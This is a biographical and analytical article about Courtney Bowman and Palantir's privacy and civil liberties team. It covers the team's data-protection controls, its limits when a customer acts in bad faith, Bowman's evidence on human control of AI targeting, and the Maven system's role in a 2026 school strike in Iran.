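# Courtney Bowman and privacy and civil liberties engineering at Palantir

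## Education, career and role at Palantir

Courtney Bowman is global director of privacy and civil liberties engineering at Palantir Technologies, a US software company whose platforms join and analyse data for governments, armed forces and businesses. He leads the privacy and civil liberties (PCL) team, whose engineers, lawyers and ethicists build limits on the use of personal data into Palantir's products and advise customers on handling that data. He studied physics and philosophy at Stanford University, worked as an analyst at Google, and joined Palantir in 2010.

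Bowman's post matters because police forces, intelligence services and immigration officers use Palantir's software to find people and decide what to do about them. Choices about which officials may open a record, or whether the system logs the search, can therefore affect people who have never heard of the company. Bowman also answers for such choices in public. When the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, pressed the company over its work for US immigration enforcement, he signed the reply that Palantir (2026) sent on 6 March.

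### What Palantir sells, and why it employs a civil liberties team

Large organisations tend to keep their records in many systems that do not work together. Palantir sells software that brings those records into one place, where staff can search, link and act on them. The company says that it does not collect or sell data itself, and that customers bring in only what they already have access to. Palantir's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the US securities regulator, describes four platforms. Gotham is the platform that defence and intelligence agencies know best. Foundry is the general data platform, and every commercial customer uses it. AIP, a newer product, connects large language models to a customer's data and operations. Apollo delivers software updates to the other three.

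Lev-Ram (2016) reported in Fortune, in *Palantir Connects the Dots With Big Data*, that Palantir's first outside investor was In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm, and that until 2010 its only customers worked in intelligence, law enforcement and defence. By early 2016 private customers brought in about three quarters of revenue. In 2025 governments again provided the majority, 54% of the year's $4.5 billion, and 74% of revenue came from the United States. Palantir had 954 customers at the end of that year.

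Palantir traces its concern with civil liberties to its founding in 2003, two years after the September 11 attacks. In the letter that Bowman signed, Palantir describes a mission of protecting the United States from terrorism without compromising privacy, at a time when the common view was that security required sacrificing privacy. Peter Thiel, one of the founders, told Lev-Ram that governments were collecting more data than they could analyse, and that if Palantir helped them make sense of it, they could stop surveilling people indiscriminately.

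That is a prediction about how agencies behave, and some evidence points against it. The Intercept's *How Peter Thiel’s Palantir Helped the NSA Spy on the Whole World* (2017) drew on documents from Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, that describe analysts at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, loading results from XKEYSCORE into Palantir. XKEYSCORE, the US National Security Agency's system for searching intercepted internet traffic, produced so much output that analysts struggled to use it. One analyst reported that Palantir had cut the initial analysis of three days' activity by at least half. In this case, better analysis made bulk collection more useful, which gave the agencies a reason to continue it.

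Palantir also has a commercial reason to maintain the team. It names data security and privacy among the main factors on which it competes, and its examples of satisfied customers include a northern European law enforcement agency and a European telecommunications company, both subject to strict data protection rules. Such customers need software that lets them obey the law and prove that they do. The team's safeguards therefore help Palantir win contracts as well as restrain how customers use the product, and Bowman's job involves both.

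### From Stanford and Google to Palantir

The most personal account of Bowman's education is Chitra Ragavan's (2020) *Courtney Bowman*, an episode of the podcast *When It Mattered*. Bowman expected a career in physics until he took a philosophy class, which made him doubt that the hard sciences alone could solve humanity's largest problems. His academic mentor tried to talk him out of the change, fearing a dead end. Ragavan was a senior adviser at Palantir from 2007 to 2015 and disclosed that she still owned equity in it, so this is a friendly portrait by a former colleague. The official biographies agree that he studied physics and philosophy at Stanford, but none gives a graduation date or the level of his degrees.

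Bowman then spent "several years" at Google working on quantitative analytics, auction design and pricing strategy, according to *Courtney Bowman*, an author biography written for O'Reilly, the technology publisher that later issued his book. Google sells advertising by auction, and designing an auction means setting the rules that decide who wins and what the winner pays, but the biography does not specify which auctions he worked on. Other biographies call him a "quantitative and economic analyst", also without giving dates. O'Reilly credits him with a decade in data analytics. If its biography dates from around the book's publication in 2015, he would have started in about 2005, roughly five years before Palantir, but this is an inference from one loose phrase.

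O'Reilly presents Bowman's years at Google as the time when he learned how analytic methods work in practice and what privacy problems they raise. That experience plausibly prepared him for the job he took in 2010 as an in-house privacy and civil liberties specialist. At first he worked mostly with public bodies in the United States, including police, criminal justice, health and social service agencies that wanted to share information with one another and had to comply with privacy law.

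The order of his later titles is clearer than their dates. In 2015, when *The Architecture of Privacy* appeared, he was still one of several specialists, according to the author notes in The Portobello Bookshop's *Ari Gesher*, a bookseller's page for one of his co-authors. He was later co-director of the team, according to two undated biographies: ITIF's *Courtney Bowman*, from a technology policy think tank in Washington, and University of Haifa's *Courtney Bowman*. Neither names the other director. Both repeat the 2015 description of his work with local government almost word for word, which suggests they date from the later 2010s.

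By May 2020 Ragavan was introducing him as director and leader of the team. That August, OODA Loop's *Courtney Bowman, Privacy and Civil Liberties Engineer, Palantir Technologies* (2020), a podcast page from a security and technology publication, also described him as its leader. He may still have had a co-director then, because the think tank's biography calls him both co-director and team lead. By April 2023, when he gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons, he was global director.

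Bowman's work broadened along with his titles. The 2015 notes mention only local government, but by August 2020 OODA Loop described him as working with local, state and international governments. The pandemic was part of the reason, as governments were then using Palantir's software to track the spread of COVID-19. Bowman spoke to Ragavan about contact tracing, which means finding and warning people who have been near an infected person. He pointed out that contact-tracing apps on mobile phones leave out people who have no phone or cannot use one well. Some of those people were also among the most exposed to the disease, so the apps could mainly help those who needed them least.

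Bowman signed the March 2026 letter as global director. The latest dated evidence that he held the post is from April 2026, when WIRED's *Palantir Employees Are Starting to Wonder if They’re the Bad Guys* identified him as head of the PCL team. He probably still held it in December 2026, but this is unconfirmed.

Most of this history comes from biographies of the kind that speakers and authors usually supply themselves. These biographies share whole sentences, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Another Courtney Bowman could work in privacy, but these biographies describe the same man, since all of them tie him to Palantir and most mention the Stanford degrees and the job at Google. Press coverage adds little. WIRED mentions him in passing in an article about staff unrest. Lev-Ram discussed Palantir and privacy at length in 2016 without naming him, and relied on Thiel and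 Alex Karp, the chief executive, for the company's side.

### Who started the team

No available source credits Bowman with founding the PCL team, and the better evidence points to his colleague John Grant. Lawfare's *John Grant*, a contributor biography from a US publication on national security law, states that Grant joined Palantir in September 2010 as its "first Civil Liberties Engineer". O'Reilly's *John Grant* gives the same description and year. Grant had been an adviser in the US Senate for nearly a decade, most recently as counsel on the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, where he handled intelligence oversight and worked on proposals to rewrite the Privacy Act, the main US law on federal agencies' use of personal records. He and Bowman later wrote *The Architecture of Privacy* with other colleagues.

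The first person to hold a job title did not necessarily found the team, and someone must have decided to hire Grant. Joe Lonsdale, another of Palantir's founders, recalled on his blog that the company built "a civil liberties group" early on, years before the idea became popular in the 2010s. This suggests that the group began before 2010. But Lonsdale mentions it alongside the company's approaches to outside experts, and he was writing from memory after he had stopped running the firm. He may have meant an informal circle that came before the engineering team.

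Palantir seems to have had some civil liberties effort in its first years and to have begun staffing it with dedicated engineers in 2010. Bowman joined that year, but no biography records the month. He may have arrived after Grant, or slightly before him under the different title of specialist. Either way, he was in the first group hired. Grant knew how Congress writes privacy law, and Bowman knew how a large technology company analyses data.

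The year may also be significant because Palantir began selling to customers outside intelligence, policing and defence in 2010. Nobody at the company links the two events in the accounts cited here, and they may be unrelated.

Palantir now describes the team as a group of engineers, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists who lead the development of privacy technology, publish research, talk to policymakers, help customers govern their data, and run discussions of ethical questions inside the company. ODI's *Basil Jennings*, a biography from the Open Data Institute in London, names Jennings as the team's UK lead and mentions his time with the Palantir staff who supported the National Health Service's pandemic response and vaccination platforms. Palantir's description omits the team's size, which makes it hard to judge how closely the team can follow the work of 954 customers.

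### The outside advisory council

Bowman's team also takes outside advice. According to The Intercept, Palantir announced in 2012, two years after Grant and Bowman arrived, that it had formed a panel of scholars and consultants called the Palantir Council of Advisors on Privacy and Civil Liberties. None of Bowman's biographies lists him as a member. ITIF says that he and his team "actively engage" with the council's members, and Palantir describes the council in the annual report as supporting the team.

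Omer Tene, a privacy scholar and former member of the council, told The Intercept that members heard about new products or client engagements and advised Palantir on how to set them up to reduce the harm to privacy. The company then decided for itself what to do, having made clear at the outset that the council was "advisory only."

In a 2022 fact sheet, Palantir calls the council an independent advisory body. It is independent in that its members are outside experts in privacy law, policy and ethics, but they cannot veto a contract, and their independence has not led to much public scrutiny. Palantir said it had written the members' nondisclosure agreement so that they could discuss anything they learned unless the company had clearly marked it confidential, which it said it rarely did. Yet when The Intercept asked current and former members about the company's work for intelligence agencies,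 all but Tene either did not reply or declined to comment, citing the agreement. Tene said he was unaware of the specific work and was not permitted to say whether intelligence contracts had caused tension on the council. Outsiders therefore have almost no way to tell whether the council has ever changed a decision at Palantir.

### Affiliations and conference appearances

Several universities and policy organisations have short biographies of Bowman on their websites, of the kind that hosts publish for speakers and contributors. The think tank and the University of Haifa both list Palantir as his affiliation and mention no position of their own, as does *Courtney Bowman*, published by RegHorizon, an organisation concerned with AI policy. None of the three specifies an event or project, so it is only an inference that he gave talks for them.

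Bowman's best-documented recent appearance was on a lunchtime panel at Harvard University on 26 March 2026, less than three weeks after the letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The Berkman Klein Center, the university's internet research centre, lists the event as *AI Surveillance, Privacy and Civil Liberties*. The subject was how to constrain governments that can now use AI to combine and act on data about individuals at a scale existing law was not designed for, and who should control that power. The other speaker was Timothy Edgar, a privacy and civil liberties lawyer who teaches at Harvard and Brown. Alan Raul, a Harvard law lecturer who chairs the board of the Future of Privacy Forum, moderated.

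In the programme, the Berkman Klein Center lists Edgar's and Raul's academic positions in detail, along with Raul's board seats, but for Bowman it lists only the job at Palantir. His other biographies mention no professorship, fellowship or directorship either. He may hold one that he leaves out, but people rarely do that in a speaker's biography. It is hard to establish what he told the Harvard audience, because the centre admitted only holders of a university ID and made no recording.

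## How the team builds privacy rules into software

*The Architecture of Privacy* (2015) is the fullest account of the PCL team's method. Bowman wrote the book with his colleagues Gesher, John Grant from the PCL team, and Daniel Slate, who had worked at Palantir as an engineering strategist and product manager. They set out to teach engineers with no legal training how to design systems that hold personal data.

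The authors argue that design decisions affect what governments and companies can do to people, so engineers should build limits on data use into a system from the start. Public debate about a new technology often centers on whether to build it or ban it, but they argue that technical controls allow choices in between. For example, an agency might hold records while its software restricts who can open them and for what reason.

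They write in the book's preface that none of their techniques protects privacy automatically, because the law often depends on whether an action was legitimate, and such judgements are hard to write into code. They expect that a fully automatic system would either block too much useful work or leave ample room for misuse, which people might miss because they trusted the system to govern itself. Paul Ohm, a law professor with a computer science degree, writes in his foreword that no technical test can establish whether a flow of personal data is acceptable, whereas security engineers can establish whether someone has broken a code.

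The authors state that the book does not represent Palantir's views, but they thank the company's engineers for building many of the designs in it and call themselves "just the messengers". The book is therefore a reasonable guide to how Palantir worked in 2015. The main source on the current products is Palantir's white paper on privacy and governance (2024), which is partly a sales document. It describes the controls that customers can switch on, but gives no figures for how many do.

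### Access control

Access controls determine which users may see, change or share which data. Bowman and his co-authors prefer fine-grained controls to crude ones that give a user access to the whole system or none of it. Fine-grained rules can cover a single record or a single cell in a table, and can treat reading, editing and discovering data as separate permissions. A user with only the discovery permission might learn that a record exists without being able to read it.

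In Palantir's software, an administrator can attach a marking to data as soon as it arrives. A marking is a label, such as "health", that restricts the data to users with the matching clearance. According to Palantir's *Security Overview*, part of its product documentation, anything that users derive from marked data also carries the marking. If someone joins a marked table of patients to an unmarked table of addresses, the combined table is marked too. Without this feature, a user could remove the protection by making a new table.

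In *Security architecture*, a chapter that O'Reilly published separately online in 2016, Bowman and colleagues insist that the software must apply privacy rules on the server. If the server sends a full record to the user's computer and relies on a program there to hide part of it, the user may find a way to see the hidden part. They also advise against letting users save data to their own machines, where only policy and trust protect it.

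Access control is good at stopping staff from browsing records unrelated to their jobs, but it cannot stop people from misusing records they are entitled to open. It also depends on the settings. If an administrator clears a whole department to see everything, the software will enforce that rule just as it would a strict one.

### Limits on what a search reveals

*Data Revelation*, a chapter by Bowman and his co-authors, is based on the difference between a right to know and a need to know. A detective, for example, may have a right to consult criminal records in general but need only a few of them for the case at hand. The chapter describes techniques that narrow what an authorised user retrieves, according to the purpose and scope of the task.

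Palantir's main method is purpose-based access control. A user applies to join a named purpose, such as planning hospital capacity in one region. If an approver agrees, the user can open the data linked to that purpose until the permission expires. A separate tool, Checkpoints, interrupts sensitive actions, such as exporting a file, and prompts the user to give a reason by ticking a box or typing an explanation. In *Lightweight Purpose Justification Service for Embedded Accountability*, Jagasia and Wee (2021) presented this kind of prompt on Palantir's behalf as a way to hold users to the legal principle that organisations should use data only for specified purposes.

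The software can also hide sensitive values until someone needs them. Palantir (2022) describes a European telecommunications company whose support staff see customers' details obscured and must record a purpose before revealing them. Staff reveal details this way several thousand times a day.

These limits make it harder to trawl through records in the hope of finding something, or to reuse data gathered for another reason. They do little against a user who lies. The telecommunications example also shows a practical problem, since few organisations could afford to have someone read several thousand explanations a day. Making the prompts more demanding could backfire, because Bowman and colleagues warn in the preface that users look for ways around any privacy feature that becomes cumbersome.

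For statistical work, Palantir offers k-anonymity, a rule under which the software displays a record only if at least *k* − 1 others share its identifying traits. With *k* = 5, a 43-year-old man in a particular postcode appears only if four other people in the data have the same age, sex and postcode. A reader then cannot tell which of the five records is his. But if all five people have the same illness, anyone who knows he is in the data learns his diagnosis. Palantir acknowledges that a risk of re-identification remains, depending on the data and context. Ohm, who has studied re-identification, argues that useful data can never be perfectly anonymous.

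### Audit logs

An audit log records what each user did and when. It may deter misuse, but its main use is to help investigators establish what happened. Palantir says it designs its logs to be append-only, meaning the system can add entries but not alter old ones, and moves them to archive storage within 24 hours. Software can also scan the entries for suspicious patterns. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a user who downloads 10,000 documents in ten seconds, which should at least trigger an alert.

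The people who run a system can interfere with its logging. The authors describe a rogue administrator who turns off logging, signs in as an ordinary user and takes data. To prevent this, they propose separating five roles: the ordinary user and the administrators of the application, the operating system, the hardware and the network. Each role has powers that the others lack, and nobody controls the system that stores the log of their own actions. Administrators connect through a "jumphost", an intermediate machine that records their commands, and a separate team reviews the records.

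The authors admit that even this arrangement has gaps. An expert may struggle to work out what a series of commands did, and a skilled administrator can disguise them. The authors therefore recommend reserving direct access for emergencies and having a second administrator review routine changes before the system applies them.

Logs are of little use unless someone reads them, and the people who read Palantir's logs usually work for the customer. The company says that customers normally feed the logs into their own security monitoring systems. The customer's investigators then decide whether a user broke the rules and what should happen next.

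### Retention and deletion

A retention policy sets how long an organisation may keep data, or how long ordinary users may see it. Deleting an expired record can be hard because users may have already copied it, merged it with other data or saved it in a backup. In *Data Retention and Data Purging*, Bowman and his co-authors describe a range of ways to purge records. They also discuss reasons to keep old data, for instance that it may still be useful or that keeping it can serve transparency. Palantir's software tracks which datasets came from which source, so an administrator can delete a record from both the original dataset and those derived from it.

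Deletion protects people against uses nobody planned when the data was collected, including uses by a future government. De Mooy, Jerome and Kasschau (2017) report that after Donald Trump's election in 2016, New York City struggled to delete an immigration database and feared losing control of it. Privacy groups were reminding companies at the time that nobody can force them to hand over data they no longer have. But deletion cannot undo misuse or remove copies taken out of the system.

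These limits are harder to maintain in an emergency, when agencies want data quickly and may keep it after the original need has passed. Bowman discussed data in a crisis on the OODAcast podcast in August 2020, during the pandemic. According to OODA Loop's published summary, even a major crisis need not put privacy and ethics at risk if an organisation has a sound data strategy, aimed at the right objectives, and a secure architecture to support it. Under the book's techniques, that would mean deciding what emergency data is for, and when it will be deleted, before collecting any. However, the summary is the host's own and is admiring, and it gives no example of an agency that kept to such a plan under pressure.

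### An illustration: one database, two users

This example is invented, but it resembles the work Bowman did across health, social service and justice agencies in his early years at Palantir. A county wants to steer people with mental illness away from jail and into treatment, so it creates a shared database of clinic visits, prescriptions, arrests and court dates. An administrator labels the medical fields "health" and the arrest reports "justice", and the county approves two purposes for using the data: coordinating care and investigating burglaries.

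A caseworker in the health department signs in under the first purpose and searches for a client. She sees his appointments and medication, and also his next court date so that she does not book a clinic visit for the same morning. She cannot open the police reports of his arrests. The search covers only people on her caseload, so a search for a neighbour's name returns nothing.

A police analyst signs in under the second purpose. He can search arrests and addresses in the district where the burglaries took place, and the same client appears because of an old conviction. The medical fields are hidden. To see one, the analyst must enter a reason and wait for a health official to approve the request, and any permission expires after a day.

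The log records both users' names, the times of their searches, the records they opened and the purposes they gave. It also records the analyst's request and the official's answer. A privacy officer who belongs to neither department reviews the entries. She receives automatic alerts about unusual activity, and each week she checks a random sample of searches against the case files.

Suppose the analyst wants to find a former partner who has moved away. He is entitled to search addresses, so the software lets him look her up when he enters the number of a real burglary case. If the privacy officer happens to check that entry, she may notice that the woman has no connection with the burglary, and the log will be strong evidence against him. But a single search is unlikely to trigger an alert, and he will have the address even if someone catches him later.

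The controls offer even less protection if the county itself has a bad purpose. Its leaders could approve a third purpose, such as listing everyone who takes a certain drug, and authorize the police to see the medical fields. Every search would then comply with the rules, and the log would show no violations. The privacy officer might object, but she works for the same leaders.

### When the customer has the bad purpose

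The main objection to the team's method, illustrated by the county's case, is that the safeguards depend on the customer's good faith, because the customer chooses the settings and employs the people who read the logs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) pressed this point after receiving the letter Bowman signed in March 2026. Its immediate concern was ELITE, the tool US immigration officers use to find addresses, but the argument applies to any customer. EFF noted that authoritarian regimes have often kept extensive logs of their own abuses. In its view, logs protect rights only if somebody uses them to detect harm and then changes the design, the access rules or the contract.

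Palantir's legal position adds to the difficulty. In its privacy statement, Palantir describes itself as "solely" a data processor when customers use its products to handle personal data. Under data protection law, a processor follows the instructions of a controller, in this case the customer, which decides why and how to use the data. This division is normal, but it leaves the most important decisions to the customer, the party the objection is about.

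In the letter, Palantir accepts that any software can be misused and says it builds its products so that investigators can trace abuse. It also says it assesses risks to rights when it takes on a customer, designs a particular use with an existing customer, or makes product decisions. It treats legal compliance as a minimum and says it "regularly" turns down work that conflicts with its values. Palantir argues that it does more good by working with powerful institutions than by avoiding them.

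The first part of this reply deals with a dishonest analyst better than a dishonest county. Traceability helps when someone in authority wants to find the abuse. If a customer's leaders don't want to find it, the useful safeguards are outside the software, above all Palantir's freedom to refuse or end a contract. According to the news site Attack of the Fanboy, a member of Bowman's team told colleagues in February 2026 that a "sufficiently malicious customer" was basically impossible to prevent at the time.

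How often Palantir uses that freedom is unknown. In the letter, the company gives no number of refusals and names no refused customer, citing confidentiality. *As Palantir's Role in Government Grows*, a critique from New York University's Stern School of Business, suggests that Palantir could disclose more without exposing secrets by publishing its governance practices and the general categories of use in high-risk contracts, along with its impact assessments and the steps it took to reduce harm.

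### The team's work and its power to stop a project

*Deployment Strategist*, Palantir's advertisement for a job on Bowman's team, gives the most practical description of the work. The team includes engineers, lawyers, ethicists and product designers. The person hired would help engineers and designers build privacy protections into products, then work with customers to set them up. Palantir prefers candidates who can spend between 25% and 75% of their time travelling, which suggests that much of this work happens at customers' sites.

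Staff on the team therefore get involved both at the design stage and after a sale, as the book advises. In *Enter the Privacy Engineer*, Bowman and his co-authors argue that design decisions alone cannot settle privacy questions, because a product keeps gaining new users and new uses. They want a privacy engineer to stay responsible for how a product is developed and used. According to Help Net Security's review of the book, *The Architecture of Privacy*, they also want this engineer to work with the legal, marketing and customer support staff, and want others, preferably from outside the company, to challenge the engineer's views.

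The team has no veto in any of these accounts. According to the advertisement, its members provide "timely and nuanced advice" to project teams, company leaders and customers. In the letter, Palantir describes refusing work as a decision of the company as a whole. Bowman may have enough influence to stop a project informally, but no published example shows him doing so. The book's definition of the job also limits what the person doing it can demand, because it requires the product to be consistent with the company's privacy values, which company leaders set.

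Almost everything known about this process comes from Palantir or its staff. Product documents are fairly good evidence that a feature exists, since paying customers would notice if it were missing. They are weak evidence that risk reviews change decisions, because outsiders don't see the reviews or the projects the team opposed.

The team's influence may therefore depend on whether privacy is profitable. Grant took up that question in "A Marketplace for Privacy: Incentives for Privacy Engineering and Innovation", a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy* (2018). Lawfare lists him as a co-author without naming anyone else. Bowman, who had already written a book with Grant, is a plausible co-author, but this is unconfirmed. Palantir's commercial argument in the 2024 white paper is that built-in controls save customers from buying separate privacy software.

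That incentive is strongest when customers want help restraining their own staff, and weaker for the people whose records are in a police or immigration database. Those people don't choose or pay for the software, so they must rely on legislators, courts and the agency's own overseers to demand strict settings.

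## Public positions on AI in weapons and on AI regulation

Bowman set out his views on military AI most fully in his evidence to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee on 20 April 2023 (transcript in *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems*, 2023). He appeared alongside Keith Dear, a former intelligence officer then working at Fujitsu; Kenneth Payne, professor of strategy at King's College London; and James Black of the research institute RAND Europe. Palantir also sent the committee a written submission that month. It has no named author, so it is evidence of the company's position but not necessarily Bowman's own.

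Bowman mainly argued that software should speed up the search for targets while people decide whether to attack. Palantir's targeting software has since spread through the US armed forces, and a strike on an Iranian school in February 2026 has raised the question of how carefully the people making those decisions check its output.

### Finding targets and deciding to attack

Bowman told the committee that time is one of the most valuable resources in war. In his example, a computer-vision model flags possible targets in satellite images for people who then decide what to do under international humanitarian law. This law requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians. It also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military gain, a rule known as proportionality.

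Later in the session, Lord Houghton asked what risks people should consider before authorising a machine to act alone. Bowman replied that machines may be very good at measuring a situation and recommending an action, but that value judgements belong to "moral human agents". He said that people do not understand how they make such judgements, so they cannot program a system to make them.

Palantir's *Submission to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee* (2023) describes the same process in more detail. After the model marks an object, the system adds intelligence from other sources and suggests weapons that could hit it. A person then decides whether the object is a legitimate target and whether the attack would be proportionate, taking into account any nearby sites on a no-strike list. Palantir believes this last decision should stay with a person.

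### What the reviewer has to do

An invented example shows how hard the person's job can be. A set of satellite images contains 10,000 objects, 20 of which are real targets. A model finds 95% of the real targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other objects, so it returns 19 real targets (0.95 × 20) and about 100 false ones (0.01 × 9,980).

The reviewer now has 119 objects to check instead of 10,000, but only 16% of them are real targets. This is because harmless objects outnumber targets by about 500 to one, so the list is mostly false alarms even though the model mistakes just 1% of harmless objects for targets. If the reviewer approves all 19 real targets on the list and correctly rejects 95 of the 100 harmless objects, about a fifth of the approved objects are still harmless. The model also misses one real target.

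The time spent on each object matters too. Reviewing the list takes about ten hours at five minutes per object and one hour at 30 seconds. The reviewer also needs information that the model lacked, because two checks of the same outdated photograph are likely to produce the same mistake.

A military can adjust the model to miss fewer targets by accepting more false alarms. Palantir expects armed forces that face very grave threats, such as a nuclear first strike, to do this. If the model in the example found 99% of targets but wrongly flagged 5% of other objects, it would flag about one more real target and about 400 more false ones.

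Measured accuracy has sometimes been much lower than in this example. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven, the US military's AI targeting programme, correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are old for AI, and they do not separate missed targets from false alarms.

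Bowman recognised part of the problem. He said that operators who do not understand a system's limits or confidence scores will struggle to make sound decisions, and that any assessment of the system's risks should take into account the training they need. Payne also recommended training to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough thought. But training does not help much if the operator has only a few seconds to decide.

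### Would a lower error rate be enough?

Dear was much more willing to hand decisions to machines. He proposed testing people and machines in the same simulator and comparing how often they make mistakes. If the machines wrongly attacked fewer objects and missed fewer targets, he argued, it would be unethical not to delegate authority to them. He thought a bereaved parent might one day sue the Ministry of Defence for relying on a person when a machine would have been safer. In his view, existing law covers such systems, and armed forces need only apply it more rigorously.

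Bowman was concerned about what this kind of test leaves out. He said that machine assistance could make military judgement depend less on sound procedure, in which a person works through distinction and proportionality, and more on measured outcomes. He left it to society to decide whether to accept that change. Palantir goes further in its submission, calling the change "a complete shift in kind" that would need new forms of oversight even if the machine made fewer errors. One reason is that a commander can ask a person why they believed a target was legitimate, and hold that person responsible for a mistake.

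Payne doubted that anyone could easily put ethics into code. He said the law of war combines two conflicting ideas, that everyone has a right to life and that commanders must sometimes weigh numbers of deaths. He also doubted that humans would keep control, and described "meaningful human control" as the last line of defence in a long retreat that began with people making each decision.

Dear's argument is strongest for questions with a right answer to test against, such as whether a vehicle is a tank or an ambulance. If a machine makes that distinction more reliably than a person, insisting on a human decision could lead to more deaths. The argument is weaker for proportionality, because no simulator can establish how many civilian deaths would be acceptable to destroy a bridge. Bowman's division of labour therefore makes most sense for proportionality, although he applied it to both kinds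 of judgment.

### Failing safely, biased data and maintenance

Bowman wanted engineers to design systems that fail safely, which includes working out when a person should step in. In its submission, Palantir suggested a manual override and a way to keep operating with the AI switched off. It also suggested screens that require users to examine the data behind an important conclusion. These ideas resemble the prompts and audit logs that Bowman's team builds to protect privacy.

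When Lord Sarfraz suggested that satellite, weather and sensor data would be accurate and unbiased, Bowman replied that "no data is unbiased". Every sensor records from a particular position and picks up only part of the spectrum, so engineers need to understand what it misses. He added that after the data is collected, someone must also check its quality, test the model and maintain it.

Maintenance matters because AI models are brittle, meaning they can fail when conditions change. Palantir explains that the word "learning" misleads people, since most machine-learning models stop changing after training. If an enemy adopts a new kind of camouflage, for example, a model will not adapt until someone updates it.

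When asked for one recommendation to the UK government, Bowman chose "field to learn", which means moving technology quickly into real operations to expose its problems. He argued that laboratory projects often fail to become useful in the field, and that engineers discover the real ethical difficulties only when they see what soldiers face. He also spoke of "near-live" and "near real-life" tests, so he was not simply proposing to experiment in combat.

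Still, learning in the field is safe only if someone measures the failures and can withdraw a bad system before it harms anyone. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians.

### Regulation

The committee's chair asked Bowman whether such improvements would need regulation and international agreement. "I do not know that regulation is necessary," he replied, though he thought it might be useful. He preferred clearer guidance and firm requirements for developers to deliver weapons that keep working over time.

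Palantir's written submission was more favourable to regulation than Bowman's answer. It suggested formal rules on brittleness, possibly as part of Article 36 reviews, the checks states make under the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol on whether a new weapon is lawful. Developers would have to state the conditions in which a system works, take responsibility for maintaining it and stop exaggerating what it can do. Bowman's answer does not rule out such rules, but the difference makes the submission an unreliable guide to his personal views.

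He also agreed with Dear and Payne that governments should not leave morality to companies. Dear had cited the East India Company as a warning and argued that businesses adopt ethical policies mainly for profit. Bowman countered that some "mission-oriented" companies make moral responsibility part of their work. He was plainly defending companies like his own, and he did not explain how an outsider could identify such companies.

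Later in 2023, Bowman and Arnav Jagasia, a lead on his team, signed Palantir's *Response to the Office of Science and Technology Policy Request for Information*, a letter to the White House about US priorities for AI. It is still a company document, but Bowman's signature makes it better evidence of what he was willing to defend. In the letter, Palantir favours rules for each industry over one law meant to cover every risk. It also asks for documentation of each model's training, intended uses and known limitations. For consequential uses, it calls for tools to monitor how people use the model.

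On AI ethics, Palantir also says in the letter that AI systems should be reliable and should support human decisions instead of replacing them. It says people should be able to trace how the systems were built and who is responsible for them, and developers should define what each system is for. It also says developers must choose between measures of fairness, because it is mathematically impossible to satisfy all of them at once, and should state which measures they use and document the consequences.

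Palantir argues that AI in weapons could limit civilian harm by reducing targeting errors, but provides no data to support this. It cites the Pentagon team behind Project Maven as its model for "field to learn" and calls Maven perhaps the government's most successful AI project. Palantir does not mention in the letter that it was a contractor on Maven.

The Lords committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. The committee recommended that the government adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, as Palantir had urged, and ensure human control throughout a weapon's life. It also wanted Britain to take a lead in international regulation. The government responded in early 2024. It accepted the need for human involvement suited to the context, but declined to adopt a definition and maintained that existing humanitarian law was a sufficient basis for regulation.

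### Maven and the human in the loop

Maven Smart System closely resembles the process Bowman described. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Project Maven began in 2017, and Palantir became its main industry partner after Google withdrew in 2018. AI models mark possible targets in satellite images and drone video with a yellow box. A user can check the label, compare the available weapons and order a strike, all in the same program.

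Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates, based on Palantir's growth claims, that it now has about 80,000. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US regional command uses it. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it stable funding.

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. Its best evidence on speed comes from army exercises in 2023 and 2024, when about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting operation from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The comparison measures productivity and does not show whether the smaller team made as few mistakes. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, or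 more than 40 an hour. Many teams were presumably working at once, and they may have prepared some targets in advance.

Palantir's customers can also decide how much the human does. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reported for the defence publisher Janes on conversations with the company in May 2026. Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defence lead, said that a human stays in the loop but the system is "adaptable to the requirement of the military" within legal limits. In one example, the software sends target information to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm the attack by releasing the missile.

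This arrangement still has a human in the loop, but it may not meet the standard Bowman set in 2023, that operators should be able to put a recommendation in context and know when to intervene. A pilot who receives finished target data may have little ability to do either. Someone else may have examined the evidence earlier, but that depends on the military's procedures, just as the strength of Palantir's privacy controls depends on what the customer decides.

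### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts the toll at over 170 and cites a New York Times report that US investigators had found the United States responsible. The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the Pentagon's findings.

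Early reports blamed people and old information for the strike on a school in Iran. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, sources said reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, but it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a comparison. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes flaws in the military's intelligence databases and a missed note that identified the building as a school.

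In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Torpey, officials involved in the review described a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on Palantir's AI. This is compatible with the earlier reports, since people can rely too heavily on software that shows them outdated information.

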